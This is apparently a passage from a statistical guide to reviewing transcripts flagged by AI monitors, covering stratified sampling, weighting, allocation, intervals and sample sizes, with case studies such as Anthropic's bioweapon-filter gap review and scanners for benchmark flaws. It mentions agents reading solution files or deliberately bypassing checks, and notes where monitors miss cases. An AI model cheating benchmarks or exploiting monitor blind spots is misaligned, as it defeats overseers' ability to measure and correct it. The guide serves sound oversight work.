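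Ordinary habits could easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose real cases tend to be in longer transcripts, and a reviewer who prefers short ones is therefore half as likely to open a real flag as a false one. On average, about 8.7% of the flags this reviewer reads would be real, compared with 16% overall. The correlation would be only about −0.04, and the reviewer might be unaware of the preference.

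Reading more transcripts in the same way would not help much. With 100,000 flags at the same precision, a reviewer with this habit who read 4,000 of them would still get about 8.7%. The usual 95% interval would be narrow, from about 7.8% to 9.6%, but centered on a biased estimate.

Meng found the same problem in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, which surveyed roughly 64,600 people before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between responding and reporting a preference for Donald Trump was only about −0.005. Meng calculated that even with 2.3 million respondents, 1% of eligible voters, a correlation of that size would make the estimate of Trump's support no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. By the same calculation, the 40 hand-picked flags in the example give an estimate about as accurate as one from five random flags.

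This defence works if the reviewer chooses transcripts by something unrelated to their content, such as the last digits of an arbitrary ID number. But drawing the sample at random would be just as easy.

### Anthropic's review of contractor conversations

Anthropic's August 2026 report also describes a review in which reviewers read every transcript in one group and a random sample from another. The transcripts were conversations between people and models, not agent runs, and the reviewers were looking for people trying to get help with biological weapons. The results therefore don't show how often agents misbehave, but the same limits apply to what the reading can prove.

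Anthropic uses outside vendors to hire people who talk to its models and judge the answers, a process known as human feedback. It also has classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on any human-feedback traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Around 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time.

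Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the human users had written during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

The 62 were therefore all the high-risk flags that came from neither Anthropic's teams nor red-teaming. Reviewers read all of them, so selection within that group could not have introduced bias. But the group made up only about 5% of the high-risk flags.

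| Source of the high-risk flags | Flagged | Read | How staff chose them | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported | Not applicable | 757 |
| Red-teaming | 378 | 30 | At random | 348 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 | All of them | 0 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 | | 1,105 |

Staff found "no clearly concerning misuse", though they identified a handful of conversations as potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate research or a weapon. If the readers judged correctly, we can conclude without any statistical estimate that none of the 62 was misuse, except possibly the dual-use cases.

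The dual-use cases are harder to classify. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's warning that sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". A conversation that isn't clearly concerning could therefore still come from a careful attacker. The worst-case bounds should count these conversations as undecided.

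The innocent explanation for the 1,135 flags from Anthropic's teams and from red-teaming is that the people involved were testing the models. This version of the shared-cause defence is plausible for most of them, but being a red-teamer doesn't rule out misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admits in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Flags from a malicious contractor in that role would have been included in this group.

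The 30 random transcripts partly check this. If staff drew them from the 378 flagged ones and none was misuse, the 95% upper limit is about 34 misuse cases in that group, or 9%. That is much lower than the worst-case limit of 348, but it does not rule out a single malicious contractor with several conversations. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust its employees, but they would have to come from something other than this review.

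The reading also cannot reveal anything the scan missed. A contractor who worded a dangerous question harmlessly enough to avoid a high-risk flag would not be among the 1,197.

Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk. One of its reasons, separate from the absence of clear misuse, is that most of the conversations were short. thezvi disputes the general idea that brief exchanges are much less dangerous, because someone stuck on one step might need only one answer. Anthropic also concludes that the episode makes it more likely that there are similar faults it doesn't know about.

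METR's published review of the report does not test this conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only the section named in its title, and the human-feedback review is in the report's part on chemical and biological weapons.

Some retellings leave out numbers that readers need to judge the review. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives the 133 million conversations and the 62 that staff read, but not the 1,197 high-risk flags or the random 30, so a reader can't tell whether the 62 were all the flags in their group or a selection from it. The post also narrows the finding, saying only that no misuse gave attackers "actionable assistance". That doesn't rule out attempts at misuse that got no useful help.

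## Drawing and stratifying the sample

Anthropic's staff read every high-risk conversation in one group and a random selection from another. This is stratified sampling, which divides a list into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. Reviewers can then read the most from the groups where they expect real cases and still estimate a rate for the whole list. To do so, they have to settle the list, the groups and the sample sizes before anyone starts reading.

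Suppose the organisation in the example has time to read 250 of its 1,000 flagged transcripts, which would take one person a little over four weeks. The monitor gave high scores to 100 of the 1,000 and lower scores to the other 900.

### Preparing the list

Reviewers should first freeze the sampling frame by saving the list of transcript IDs, each transcript's score, and the monitor's version and threshold. If someone lowers the threshold halfway through and the monitor flags 200 more transcripts, those 200 had no chance of selection, so the sample describes only the flags at the old threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze a list of 1,440 outputs before drawing 240 for people to check in *EVOCOWORK*, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. They kept the outputs that had scored zero, because a mistake by the automatic judge matters most there.

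Every transcript on the list needs a chance of selection above zero. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of research funding in administrative texts, based each text's chance of selection on the amount of money involved, so 391 texts with no positive amount could never be selected. This works for estimating total dollars, but the sample cannot be used to estimate how many of those 391 texts concern research.

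Reviewers also need to remove duplicate records of the same run. If a logging system saved one run under two IDs, that run would have two chances of selection and count twice in the total. Ten attempts by one model at the same puzzle are separate runs and should all stay, because deleting nine of them would change the rate per run. Liu, Chen and colleagues kept similar outputs on their list but sampled at most two per task. A cap like this stops one task from dominating the sample, but it also changes the chances of selection, so the final estimate has to adjust for it.

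### Choosing the strata

Strata can be based on anything reviewers know about every transcript before reading it, such as the monitor's score, the suspected severity, the task, the model or the period. Each transcript must belong to exactly one stratum. The most useful strata separate transcripts whose flags are likely to be correct from those whose flags are not, so the monitor's score is usually the best place to start. For example, the suspicion scale in *SWE-Marathon* has natural cut-offs at about 0.3, where an agent takes its first suspicious step, such as reading a solution file, and at 0.85, which marks a deliberate bypass.

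The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped models' answers by how confident the models said they were. Several models were far too confident, but the estimates of accuracy had almost no bias because the researchers drew at random within each group and weighted the groups by size. Uninformative scores make a stratified estimate less precise than it could be, but do not bias it.

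In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of stratifying samples by informative scores. They used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers and already had every human verdict, so they could check each estimate against the truth. Samples drawn without score strata had 7% to 62% more mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) than samples of the same size spread over ten score bands. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the scores at random.

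A transcript may fit several categories. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for agents, assigned each passage to the rarest category it matched. The categories ranged from 5,266 passages to about 247,000, so a simple random sample would have included almost nothing from the rare ones. An organisation with several monitors can also stratify transcripts by how much the monitors disagree. *Counting Under Disagreement* had three language models vote on each text and formed six strata from the votes, from a unanimous yes to a unanimous no.

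Reviewers can easily create too many strata. The UK AI Security Institute's 71 puzzles and nine models make 639 combinations, so 250 readings would leave most of them empty. In one of Liu, Zou and colleagues' tests, 100 human verdicts were spread across 40 strata, 30 of which received only two each. Halving the number of strata reduced the error. Stratifying by the score and perhaps one other characteristic is probably enough for most reviews of flagged transcripts.

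### Simple random, systematic and stratified selection

In a simple random sample, every possible set of 250 transcripts is equally likely to be drawn. Such a sample would contain 25 high-scoring flags on average, but could easily contain 17 or 33 by chance.

For a systematic sample, the reviewer orders the list, picks a random starting point among the first four transcripts, and takes every fourth one from there. Each transcript again has a one-in-four chance. If the reviewer first sorts the list by task, model and date, the sample will cover each of them roughly in proportion, without hundreds of separate strata. A repeating pattern in the list can skew the sample. If nine models took turns and the reviewer read every ninth transcript, the whole sample would come from one model. The error of a systematic sample is also hard to calculate from the sample itself. *Counting Under Disagreement*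 put the texts in random order within each stratum before selecting systematically, which removes any pattern but gives up the benefit of sorting.

In a stratified sample, the reviewer sets the number of transcripts to draw from each stratum and picks them at random within it. This guarantees that small but important groups appear, and it lets the reviewer sample some groups at higher rates than others.

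Drawing a fixed number of transcripts from each stratum prevents a mismatch between the number the sample is meant to represent and the number that exist. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which studies software for hiding race in prosecutors' files, instead gave each document its own independent chance of selection. The plan was to read 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones, but the draw produced 78 and 25. If each sampled document represented as many documents as planned, the 103 would represent about 5,530, but only 4,879 existed.

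Whichever method reviewers use, they should record the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Anyone with the seed, the code and the list in its original order can then reproduce the sample. Reviewers should choose the seed only once, because trying several until the sample looks manageable amounts to choosing the sample by hand.

After the draw, nobody should swap one transcript for another, even if a log is broken or a run is 50,000 words long. Long and broken transcripts may differ from the rest in the very behavior the review is meant to measure. Liu, Chen and colleagues repaired outputs that failed to open because of technical faults. If a transcript can't be repaired, it stays in the sample as undecided.

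### Weighting what the readers find

Suppose the team reads all 100 high-scoring flags and confirms 70, then draws 150 of the 900 lower-scoring flags at random and confirms 15. It has confirmed 85 of the 250 flags it read, or 34%. That is more than twice the estimated precision across all 1,000 flags, which is 16%, because the team read every high-scoring flag but only one in six of the others.

To correct for this, the team gives each transcript a weight, the number of transcripts in the frame that it stands for. The weight is one divided by the transcript's chance of selection. Each high-scoring transcript was certain to be read, so it stands only for itself. Each lower-scoring one had a chance of 150 in 900 and stands for six. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general rule in 1952:

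estimated number of real positives = sum of (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) over all transcripts read

Here yᵢ is 1 if transcript i is real and 0 if it is not, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. In the example:

(70 × 1) + (15 × 6) = 160

Dividing by the 1,000 flags gives a precision of 16%.

Two sums help to catch mistakes. In this design, the weights of all the transcripts read should add up to the size of the frame, and 100 × 1 plus 150 × 6 is 1,000. The chances of selection across the whole frame should add up to the number of transcripts read, and 100 × 1 plus 900 × ⅙ is 250. *Chapter 4 Unequal probability sampling*, from an online statistics text, states this second rule for any sample of fixed size.

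The estimate also needs an interval. For each stratum, with N transcripts in the frame, n of them read, and s² as the variance of the verdicts, the variance of the estimated total is:

N² × (1 − n ÷ N) × s² ÷ n

The term in brackets is zero when the team reads every flagged transcript in a stratum, so the high-scoring stratum adds no sampling error. For the lower-scoring stratum, s² is about 0.09, and the formula gives a variance of about 408 and a standard error, its square root, of about 20 flags. A 95% interval of roughly two standard errors either way runs from 120 to 200 real positives, or a precision of 12% to 20%. This interval covers only sampling error, not wrong verdicts or unflagged transcripts.

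Undecided transcripts carry weights too. If the readers confirmed 15 of the 150 lower-scoring transcripts and could not decide on five others, the estimate would be 160 if none of the five were real and 190 if all were. The team should report both figures.

Weights make no difference within a stratum where every transcript had the same chance of being selected. The team can therefore report, without weighting, that 70% of the high-scoring flags and about 10% of the lower-scoring ones are real. *Dear Algo* (2026), on a search and recommendation system, applies the same reasoning to an automatic relevance judge. The weights cancel in the share of accepted results that are relevant, but they are necessary for any figure that combines accepted and rejected results.

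Sampling weights make no difference if every stratum has the same sampling rate. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) checked 1,000 of 19,405 research records, sampling from two databases in proportion to their size. Each sampled record therefore represented about 19.4 records, whichever database it came from.

### Dividing the reading between strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the readings as it has of the list. With 250 readings, the team would read 25 high-scoring flags and 225 lower-scoring ones.

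Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes into account how much the verdicts vary within each stratum. If nearly every transcript in a stratum gets the same verdict, a few readings are enough to estimate its rate. A stratum where half are real needs many more. The number to read in stratum h is:

nₕ = n × (Nₕ × Sₕ) ÷ sum of (Nⱼ × Sⱼ) over all strata

Here n is the total number of readings, Nₕ is the size of the stratum and Sₕ is the standard deviation of its verdicts, about √(p × (1 − p)) when a share p of its flags is real. Nₕ × Sₕ is 100 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 45.8 for the high-scoring stratum and 900 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 270 for the lower-scoring one. The high-scoring stratum therefore gets 45.8 ÷ 315.8 of the readings, or about 36 of the 250. Its verdicts vary more, but it contains only a tenth of the flags.

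| Design for 250 readings | High-scoring flags read | Lower-scoring flags read | Real cases found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 25 | About 225 | 40 | 20.1 |
| Stratified, proportional | 25 | 225 | 40 | 17.5 |
| Stratified, Neyman | 36 | 214 | 47 | 17.3 |
| All high-scoring flags, rest at random | 100 | 150 | 85 | 20.1 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but it barely improves on proportional allocation. Reading all the high-scoring flags gives an estimate no more precise than one from a simple random sample, because it leaves fewer readings for the stratum that contributes most of the uncertainty.

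A team may still have good reasons to read every transcript in that stratum. Seven in ten are real cases, and somebody may need to repair a benchmark, warn a user or stop an agent as a result. Under Neyman allocation, the team would find about 25 of the 70 real cases and leave the other 45 unread. Neyman allocation could match the precision of the read-everything design with about 197 readings, but many teams would accept about 53 more readings to find those 45 cases.

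Neyman allocation also depends on the standard deviations, which nobody knows before the reading starts. Choi and colleagues tested how much knowing them exactly would help. They repeatedly drew 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test and estimated its accuracy. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they drew equally from each confidence band, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement over equal allocation came from sampling each band in proportion to its size.

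Estimating the standard deviations from automatic scores can make the results less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Compared with proportional allocation, it reduced the mean squared error for 13 of them, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one system. The automatic judge had given the answers in that system's top score band near-certain scores for being supported. The estimated standard deviation of human verdicts there was therefore very small, which cut the band's quota from 25 readings to five, but people found only 77% of those answers supported. A monitor that gives many harmless transcripts near-certain scores would cause the same misallocation.

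A small pilot reading may not help either. Suppose the team first reads ten lower-scoring flags. There is about a 35% chance that none is real. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further readings to the stratum, even though it contains 90 real positives. In one test in *TS-Neyman* (2026), quotas based on a pilot produced 1.3 to 15.7 times the error of the ideal allocation, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 times for equal quotas. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that in randomised experiments, too, a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than an equal split, particularly if the groups vary by similar amounts.

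Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata, which is a sensible default for estimating the precision of a set of flags. It is less suitable when the frame includes unflagged transcripts. In the example, if the 250 readings were allocated proportionally across all 100,000 transcripts, only two or three would go to flagged ones.

However a team divides its reading, it needs to include some low-scoring transcripts, because a monitor can give low scores to a whole type of case. For the same reason, the method in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which uses cheap models to filter database records, guarantees every record a minimum chance of selection.

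### Four scanners for benchmark flaws

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used a stratified design to test four monitors, which they call scanners, on agent transcripts. The scanners check for benchmark faults, some of which also let agents cheat. The faults are answers left within the agent's reach, broken tools, tasks an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the form of the answer.

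GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners and scored every transcript from 0 to 3. A 2 means a clear flaw, a 3 means the flaw also affects whether runs pass, and both counted as flags. The researchers developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and tested them on another set from five benchmarks.

They expected real flaws to be rare and a simple random sample to contain few of them, so they divided the test transcripts by benchmark and by whether the scanner had flagged them. They aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but some groups were likely to fall short. For example, the scanners for leaked answers wrongly flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, probably because finding hidden information is part of the task, so there would be few unflagged runs to draw.

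People read 742 transcripts across the four scanners. The researchers weighted each transcript by the size of its stratum divided by the number of transcripts read from that stratum, again using the Horvitz-Thompson rule. The percentages below are weighted estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Flaw | Transcripts read | Flaws confirmed | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6 specificity |
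|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within reach | 333 of 1,081 | 62 | 70% (58–84) | 84% (82–86) | 42% (33–53) | 95% (93–97) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 of 895 | 20 | 25% (13–51) | 97% (96–98) | 45% (27–70) | 89% (87–91) |
| Open to guessing | 79 of 256 | 19 | 93% (80–100) | 86% (80–92) | 44% (29–64) | 94% (89–98) |
| Broken tools | 167 of 895 | 10 | 74% (42–100) | 89% (88–90) | 17% (0–46) | 92% (91–93) |

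Neither model was consistently better. When the researchers counted a flag from either model, sensitivity was 75% for answers within reach, 61% for unclear formats, 93% for guessing and 78% for broken tools. Specificity was between 80% and 87%.

The weights changed some of these results a great deal. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of unclear answer format, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. The weighted sensitivity is 25%, because the missed cases represented many more unread transcripts than the flagged ones did. For all four of GPT-5.4's scanners, weighted and unweighted precision agree to the nearest percentage point: 39% for answers within reach, 37% for unclear formats, 62% for guessing and 16% for broken tools.

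Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed cases of a flaw to estimate a scanner's sensitivity usefully. Although they heavily oversampled flagged transcripts, they found only 62 cases of answers within reach and at most 20 of any other flaw. The sensitivity intervals are therefore wide. Sonnet 4.6's scanner for broken tools, for example, might catch anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the cases. The specificity intervals are much narrower because transcripts without flaws were plentiful.

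The published rates for GPT-5.4 imply that the 895 transcripts scanned for broken tools contained only about 25 real cases, so reviewers would have fallen far short of 100 even if they had read every transcript. Stratified sampling can increase the share of rare cases in a sample, but a team that needs more cases than its transcripts contain has to collect more transcripts.

Another weakness of the test is that the readers could see the scanners' output while making their own judgments. If the output swayed them, their verdicts would agree with the scanners too often, and the scanners would look better than they are.

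Dividing the transcripts by benchmark was useful because the scanners' mistakes clustered in particular benchmarks. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary replies from the simulated customer for leaked answers, while Sonnet 4.6 did not. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, GPT-5.4 often reported difficulty setting up the software as a broken tool, although the setup is part of the task. A sample with too many transcripts from either benchmark would have given a misleading overall rate.

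### Checking the labels on failed office tasks

EvoCowork's developers used a different design to check how their software had classified agents' failures. Fixed rules sorted the failures into seven categories, including incorrect facts and files that contradict each other. When no rule matched, an AI agent helped choose the category.

Liu, Chen and colleagues drew 160 cases: 20 from each category and 20 that had matched no rule. They spread the sample across 11 combinations of model and agent software so that no combination supplied more than a quarter of any category. They also sampled the agent-assisted cases at twice their share of the list, because a fixed rule constrained the decision least in those cases.

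Sampling uncertain cases at double the normal rate lets reviewers read more of the cases where mistakes are likely, but those cases then need smaller weights. Suppose a category contains 200 cases, and the uncertain ones are the 20 that were agent-assisted. A proportional sample of 20 would include two agent-assisted cases, and every sampled case would represent ten. At double the rate, the sample would include four agent-assisted cases, each representing five, and the other 16 would each represent just over 11.

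Two reviewers labelled each case without seeing the software's category, and a third settled any disagreement. They found no classification errors in the 160 cases. This is good evidence that the classification works, though it is stronger for some categories than for others. The published rates imply that about 990 runs contained incorrect facts or calculations, while about 40 contained files that contradicted each other. Reviewers read 20 cases from each category, so each case represents about 50 runs in the larger category and two in the smaller.

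If the draws behaved like simple random samples, finding no errors in 20 cases would be compatible with up to about 140 wrong labels in the larger category but only about four in the smaller. Taking the same number from each category is therefore a good way to check that every category makes sense, but the team would have estimated the overall error rate better by reading more cases about incorrect facts.

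### Does random reading waste expert time?

Experts may object to spending weeks on random transcripts when they could follow the most alarming leads. In the example, their objection is reasonable. At 40 minutes each, the 100 high-scoring flags take about 67 hours to review and yield 70 real cases, or roughly one an hour. The 150 lower-scoring flags take 100 hours and yield 15, or one every six or seven hours.

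Reading transcripts at random is also a poor way to find a single very serious incident. If one of the 900 lower-scoring flags were far more serious than the rest, a random sample of 150 would miss it five times out of six. An experienced investigator who searched for particular commands, or followed one agent's messages to another, might find it in an afternoon.

The solution is to treat estimating rates and searching for serious cases as separate jobs. Searchers can use any method they like, including hunches, and report the cases they confirm. The rates come from a random sample, which can be fairly small. Specialists don't have to read the whole random sample if other trained people can make the initial judgments and send them the difficult cases.

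The team needs to keep the results of the random sample separate from those of the targeted search. Suppose the team has finished its random sample and a searcher then finds ten more real cases among the lower-scoring flags. If someone adds them to the sample, it will appear to contain 25 real cases in 160 readings, and the estimate for all 1,000 flags will rise from 160 to about 211. The ten cases may be urgent, but they were not drawn at random, so they do not represent any unread transcripts.

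If the search comes first, the team can properly include its results by putting all the transcripts the searchers read into one separate stratum, where each has a weight of one, and drawing the random sample from the rest. The same method can work for the reviewer who picked 40 flags by hand and found them all false. Those 40 become a stratum with no real positives, and the other 960 become the frame for a random draw. If the reviewer then read 140 of the 960 and confirmed 23, each flag read would represent about 6.9 flags, giving an estimate of about 158 real positives.

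Reading flags at random can also improve the search. The 15 real cases among the lower-scoring flags are examples of what a search that starts with the highest scores would miss, and searchers can then look for similar ones.

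## How many transcripts to read

The number of transcripts a team needs to read depends on what it wants to claim and how precisely, so it should settle both first. A team needs about 200 randomly chosen flagged transcripts to estimate, to within five percentage points, what share of flags are real. Showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.3% of runs takes about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, and the readers must find no cases in them. Measuring a monitor's sensitivity from a random sample can take tens of thousands of transcripts when cases are rare.

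### Intervals for a rate

The reader who had three weeks confirmed 29 of 180 randomly drawn flags, or 16.1%. Another random sample of 180 would probably give a slightly different share, so the estimate needs an interval.

The best-known formula for a 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) ÷ n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of transcripts read. It is unreliable when readers find few cases. If they find one real flag in 40 transcripts, the interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%. If they find none, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true share is certain to be zero.

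Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p̂ + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 29 of 180 is 11.5% to 22.2%, or 115 to 222 of the 1,000 flags. For 1 of 40, it is 0.4% to 12.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of an approximation. For 29 real flags in a sample of 180, it runs from 11.1% to 22.3%. The limits are set so that if the true rate were 11.1%, a sample of 180 would contain 29 or more real flags only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22.3%, the sample would contain 29 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

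Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate based on 15 to 100 items. For samples under 100, Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies. If all 40 flags in a sample are false, every resample will also contain only false flags, so the bootstrap interval has no width.

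Both intervals assume that every transcript had the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the team should use the weighted estimate and its variance instead.

### Why a fixed percentage misleads

Some reviewers aim to check a fixed share of a dataset, such as 25%. But the precision of an estimate depends far more on how many transcripts they read than on what fraction that is. For a random sample of n transcripts from a frame of N, the margin of error is roughly:

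1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) × √(1 − n ÷ N)

The frame's size appears only in the last term, the finite-population correction, which is close to 1 unless the team reads a large part of the frame. The table shows the margin of error when 16% of the flags are real.

| Flags in the frame | Number in a 25% sample | Margin from the 25% sample | Margin from 250 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | ±12.4 points | None, as the team can read all 100 |
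| 1,000 | 250 | ±3.9 points | ±3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | ±1.2 points | ±4.5 points |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | ±0.4 points | ±4.5 points |

A 25% sample of the smallest frame is too small to estimate the rate well. In the largest frame, the same percentage would take one person about eight years to read and would give more precision than most decisions need.

Choosing the margin of error first makes more sense. If about 16% of flags are real, estimating that rate to within five percentage points requires reading 172 transcripts from a set of 1,000, or 207 from a set of 100,000, so a set a hundred times larger requires only 35 more. A team with no idea of the rate can assume 50%, which requires the most reading. It would then need 278 transcripts from a set of 1,000, or about 385 from a very large set. Halving the margin requires about four times as many transcripts, or somewhat fewer if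 the set is small.

A margin of five percentage points is useless for a rare behaviour. In the example, where the prevalence is 0.2%, a team would have to read about 7,100 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 100,000 to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points. That would take one person more than two years.

The fraction of flagged transcripts read does matter when the aim is to find real cases and deal with them, because a random quarter of the flagged transcripts contains, on average, only a quarter of the real cases among them.

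### When readers find nothing

Suppose a team reads n random transcripts and none is real. If a share p of the frame were real, each reading would have a chance of 1 − p of being false, and all n would be false with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers read n randomly sampled transcripts and find no cases of a behavior, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 40 transcripts, the limit is 7.2%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large. This approximation is called the rule of three.

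These formulas assume an infinite frame. For a finite frame, the limit on the number of real positives is approximately the exact share multiplied by (N − (n − 1) ÷ 2), rounded down. The last column below shows the results of exact counting for the 1,000 flags.

| Random readings, all false | Exact upper limit | Rule of three | Most real positives among 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 70 |
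| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 28 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4 |

The correction is small for 40 readings but worth making for 500, where the uncorrected limit would be five real positives instead of four.

Software may give an upper limit higher than 7.2% for the same data. The 7.2% limit allows the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end. For none in 40, the two-sided upper limit is 8.8% by both the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson methods. Either the one-sided or the two-sided limit is acceptable if reviewers state which one they used.

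A plan that depends on finding no cases can easily fail even when the claim it tests is true. To show that the behaviour occurs in under 0.3% of runs, the team in the example would need about 1,000 random transcripts with no cases. The true rate is 0.2%, but a sample of that size would contain no cases only about one time in seven. If the true rate were 0.03%, a tenth of the limit, the sample would contain no cases about 74% of the time.

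Reviewers can continue after finding a case, but the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n for one case and 6.3 ÷ n for two, where n is the number of transcripts read. A team that wants to allow for one case and still keep the limit under 0.3% should plan to read about 1,580 transcripts from the start.

### Allowing for readers who miss cases

So far the readers have made no mistakes. If they recognise only some of the real cases, finding none is weaker evidence. With a reader sensitivity of Se, each random reading turns up a case with probability p × Se, so the number needed to rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence is:

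n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × Se)

| Rate to rule out | Readers catch every case | Readers catch 80% | Readers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

A team that has already read its transcripts can adjust the earlier upper limit by dividing it by the readers' sensitivity. If the readers of the random 40 catch 80% of cases, the limit rises from 7.2% to 9.0%.

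Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to plan their test of scanners. They estimate that ruling out a 5% rate of benchmark flaws takes about 75 transcripts for human readers at 80% sensitivity and about 120 for scanners at 50%, which matches the table. For a 2.5% rate, their appendix gives 199 transcripts at 50% sensitivity and 99 at 100%, but the formula gives 239 and 119. Their figures are correct for a 3% rate. A team that read 199 transcripts at 50% sensitivity to rule out a 2.5% rate would have about 92% confidence, not 95%.

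The calculation assumes that someone checks every suspected case, so that no false positives remain. It also assumes that readers are equally likely to catch every case. If they never recognise one kind of misconduct, reading more transcripts will not put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

Missed cases also make a rate harder to estimate. If readers find a share q = p × Se and the team divides by Se to correct for the misses, a margin of e requires:

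n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) ÷ (Se × e)²

For a 10% rate and a margin of five points, Mohl and colleagues give sample sizes of 147 transcripts at 95% sensitivity, 177 at 80% and 292 at 50%. All three match this formula. They recommend about 200 transcripts as a general target. At 80% sensitivity, 200 transcripts keep the margin under five points for rates up to 10% and at about eight points for a rate of 40%.

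To estimate a scanner's sensitivity, Mohl and colleagues set a target of 100 confirmed cases, which they say gives a margin of ±8.5 points if the true sensitivity is 85%. They say they used the normal approximation, but that gives ±7.0. Their figure matches the lower side of the Clopper-Pearson interval for 85 of 100, which runs from 76.5% to 91.4%. Because ±8.5 is the wider margin, a team that plans with it will not collect too few cases.

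A team reading transcripts at random would need about 1,000 to find 100 cases at a prevalence of 10%, and about 50,000 at the example's 0.2%.

### Several runs of the same task

Ten runs of the same task often resemble each other. For example, if the agent can open a file that contains the answer, it may use that answer in several of the runs, so a reviewer learns less from reading the tenth run than from reading a run of a new task.

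Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If a sample has m transcripts from each task, the variance of the estimate is larger than for the same number of independent transcripts by a factor of:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they always get the same verdict. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size of 200 transcripts can vary widely.

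| Tasks | Runs read per task | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 30 |

With 20 tasks, the margin for a 10% rate is about ±8 points, compared with ±4 for 200 independent transcripts. If readers found no cases, the upper limit would be about 5.4% instead of 1.5%. Reading more runs of the same 20 tasks would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67. The team should spread its reading over more tasks.

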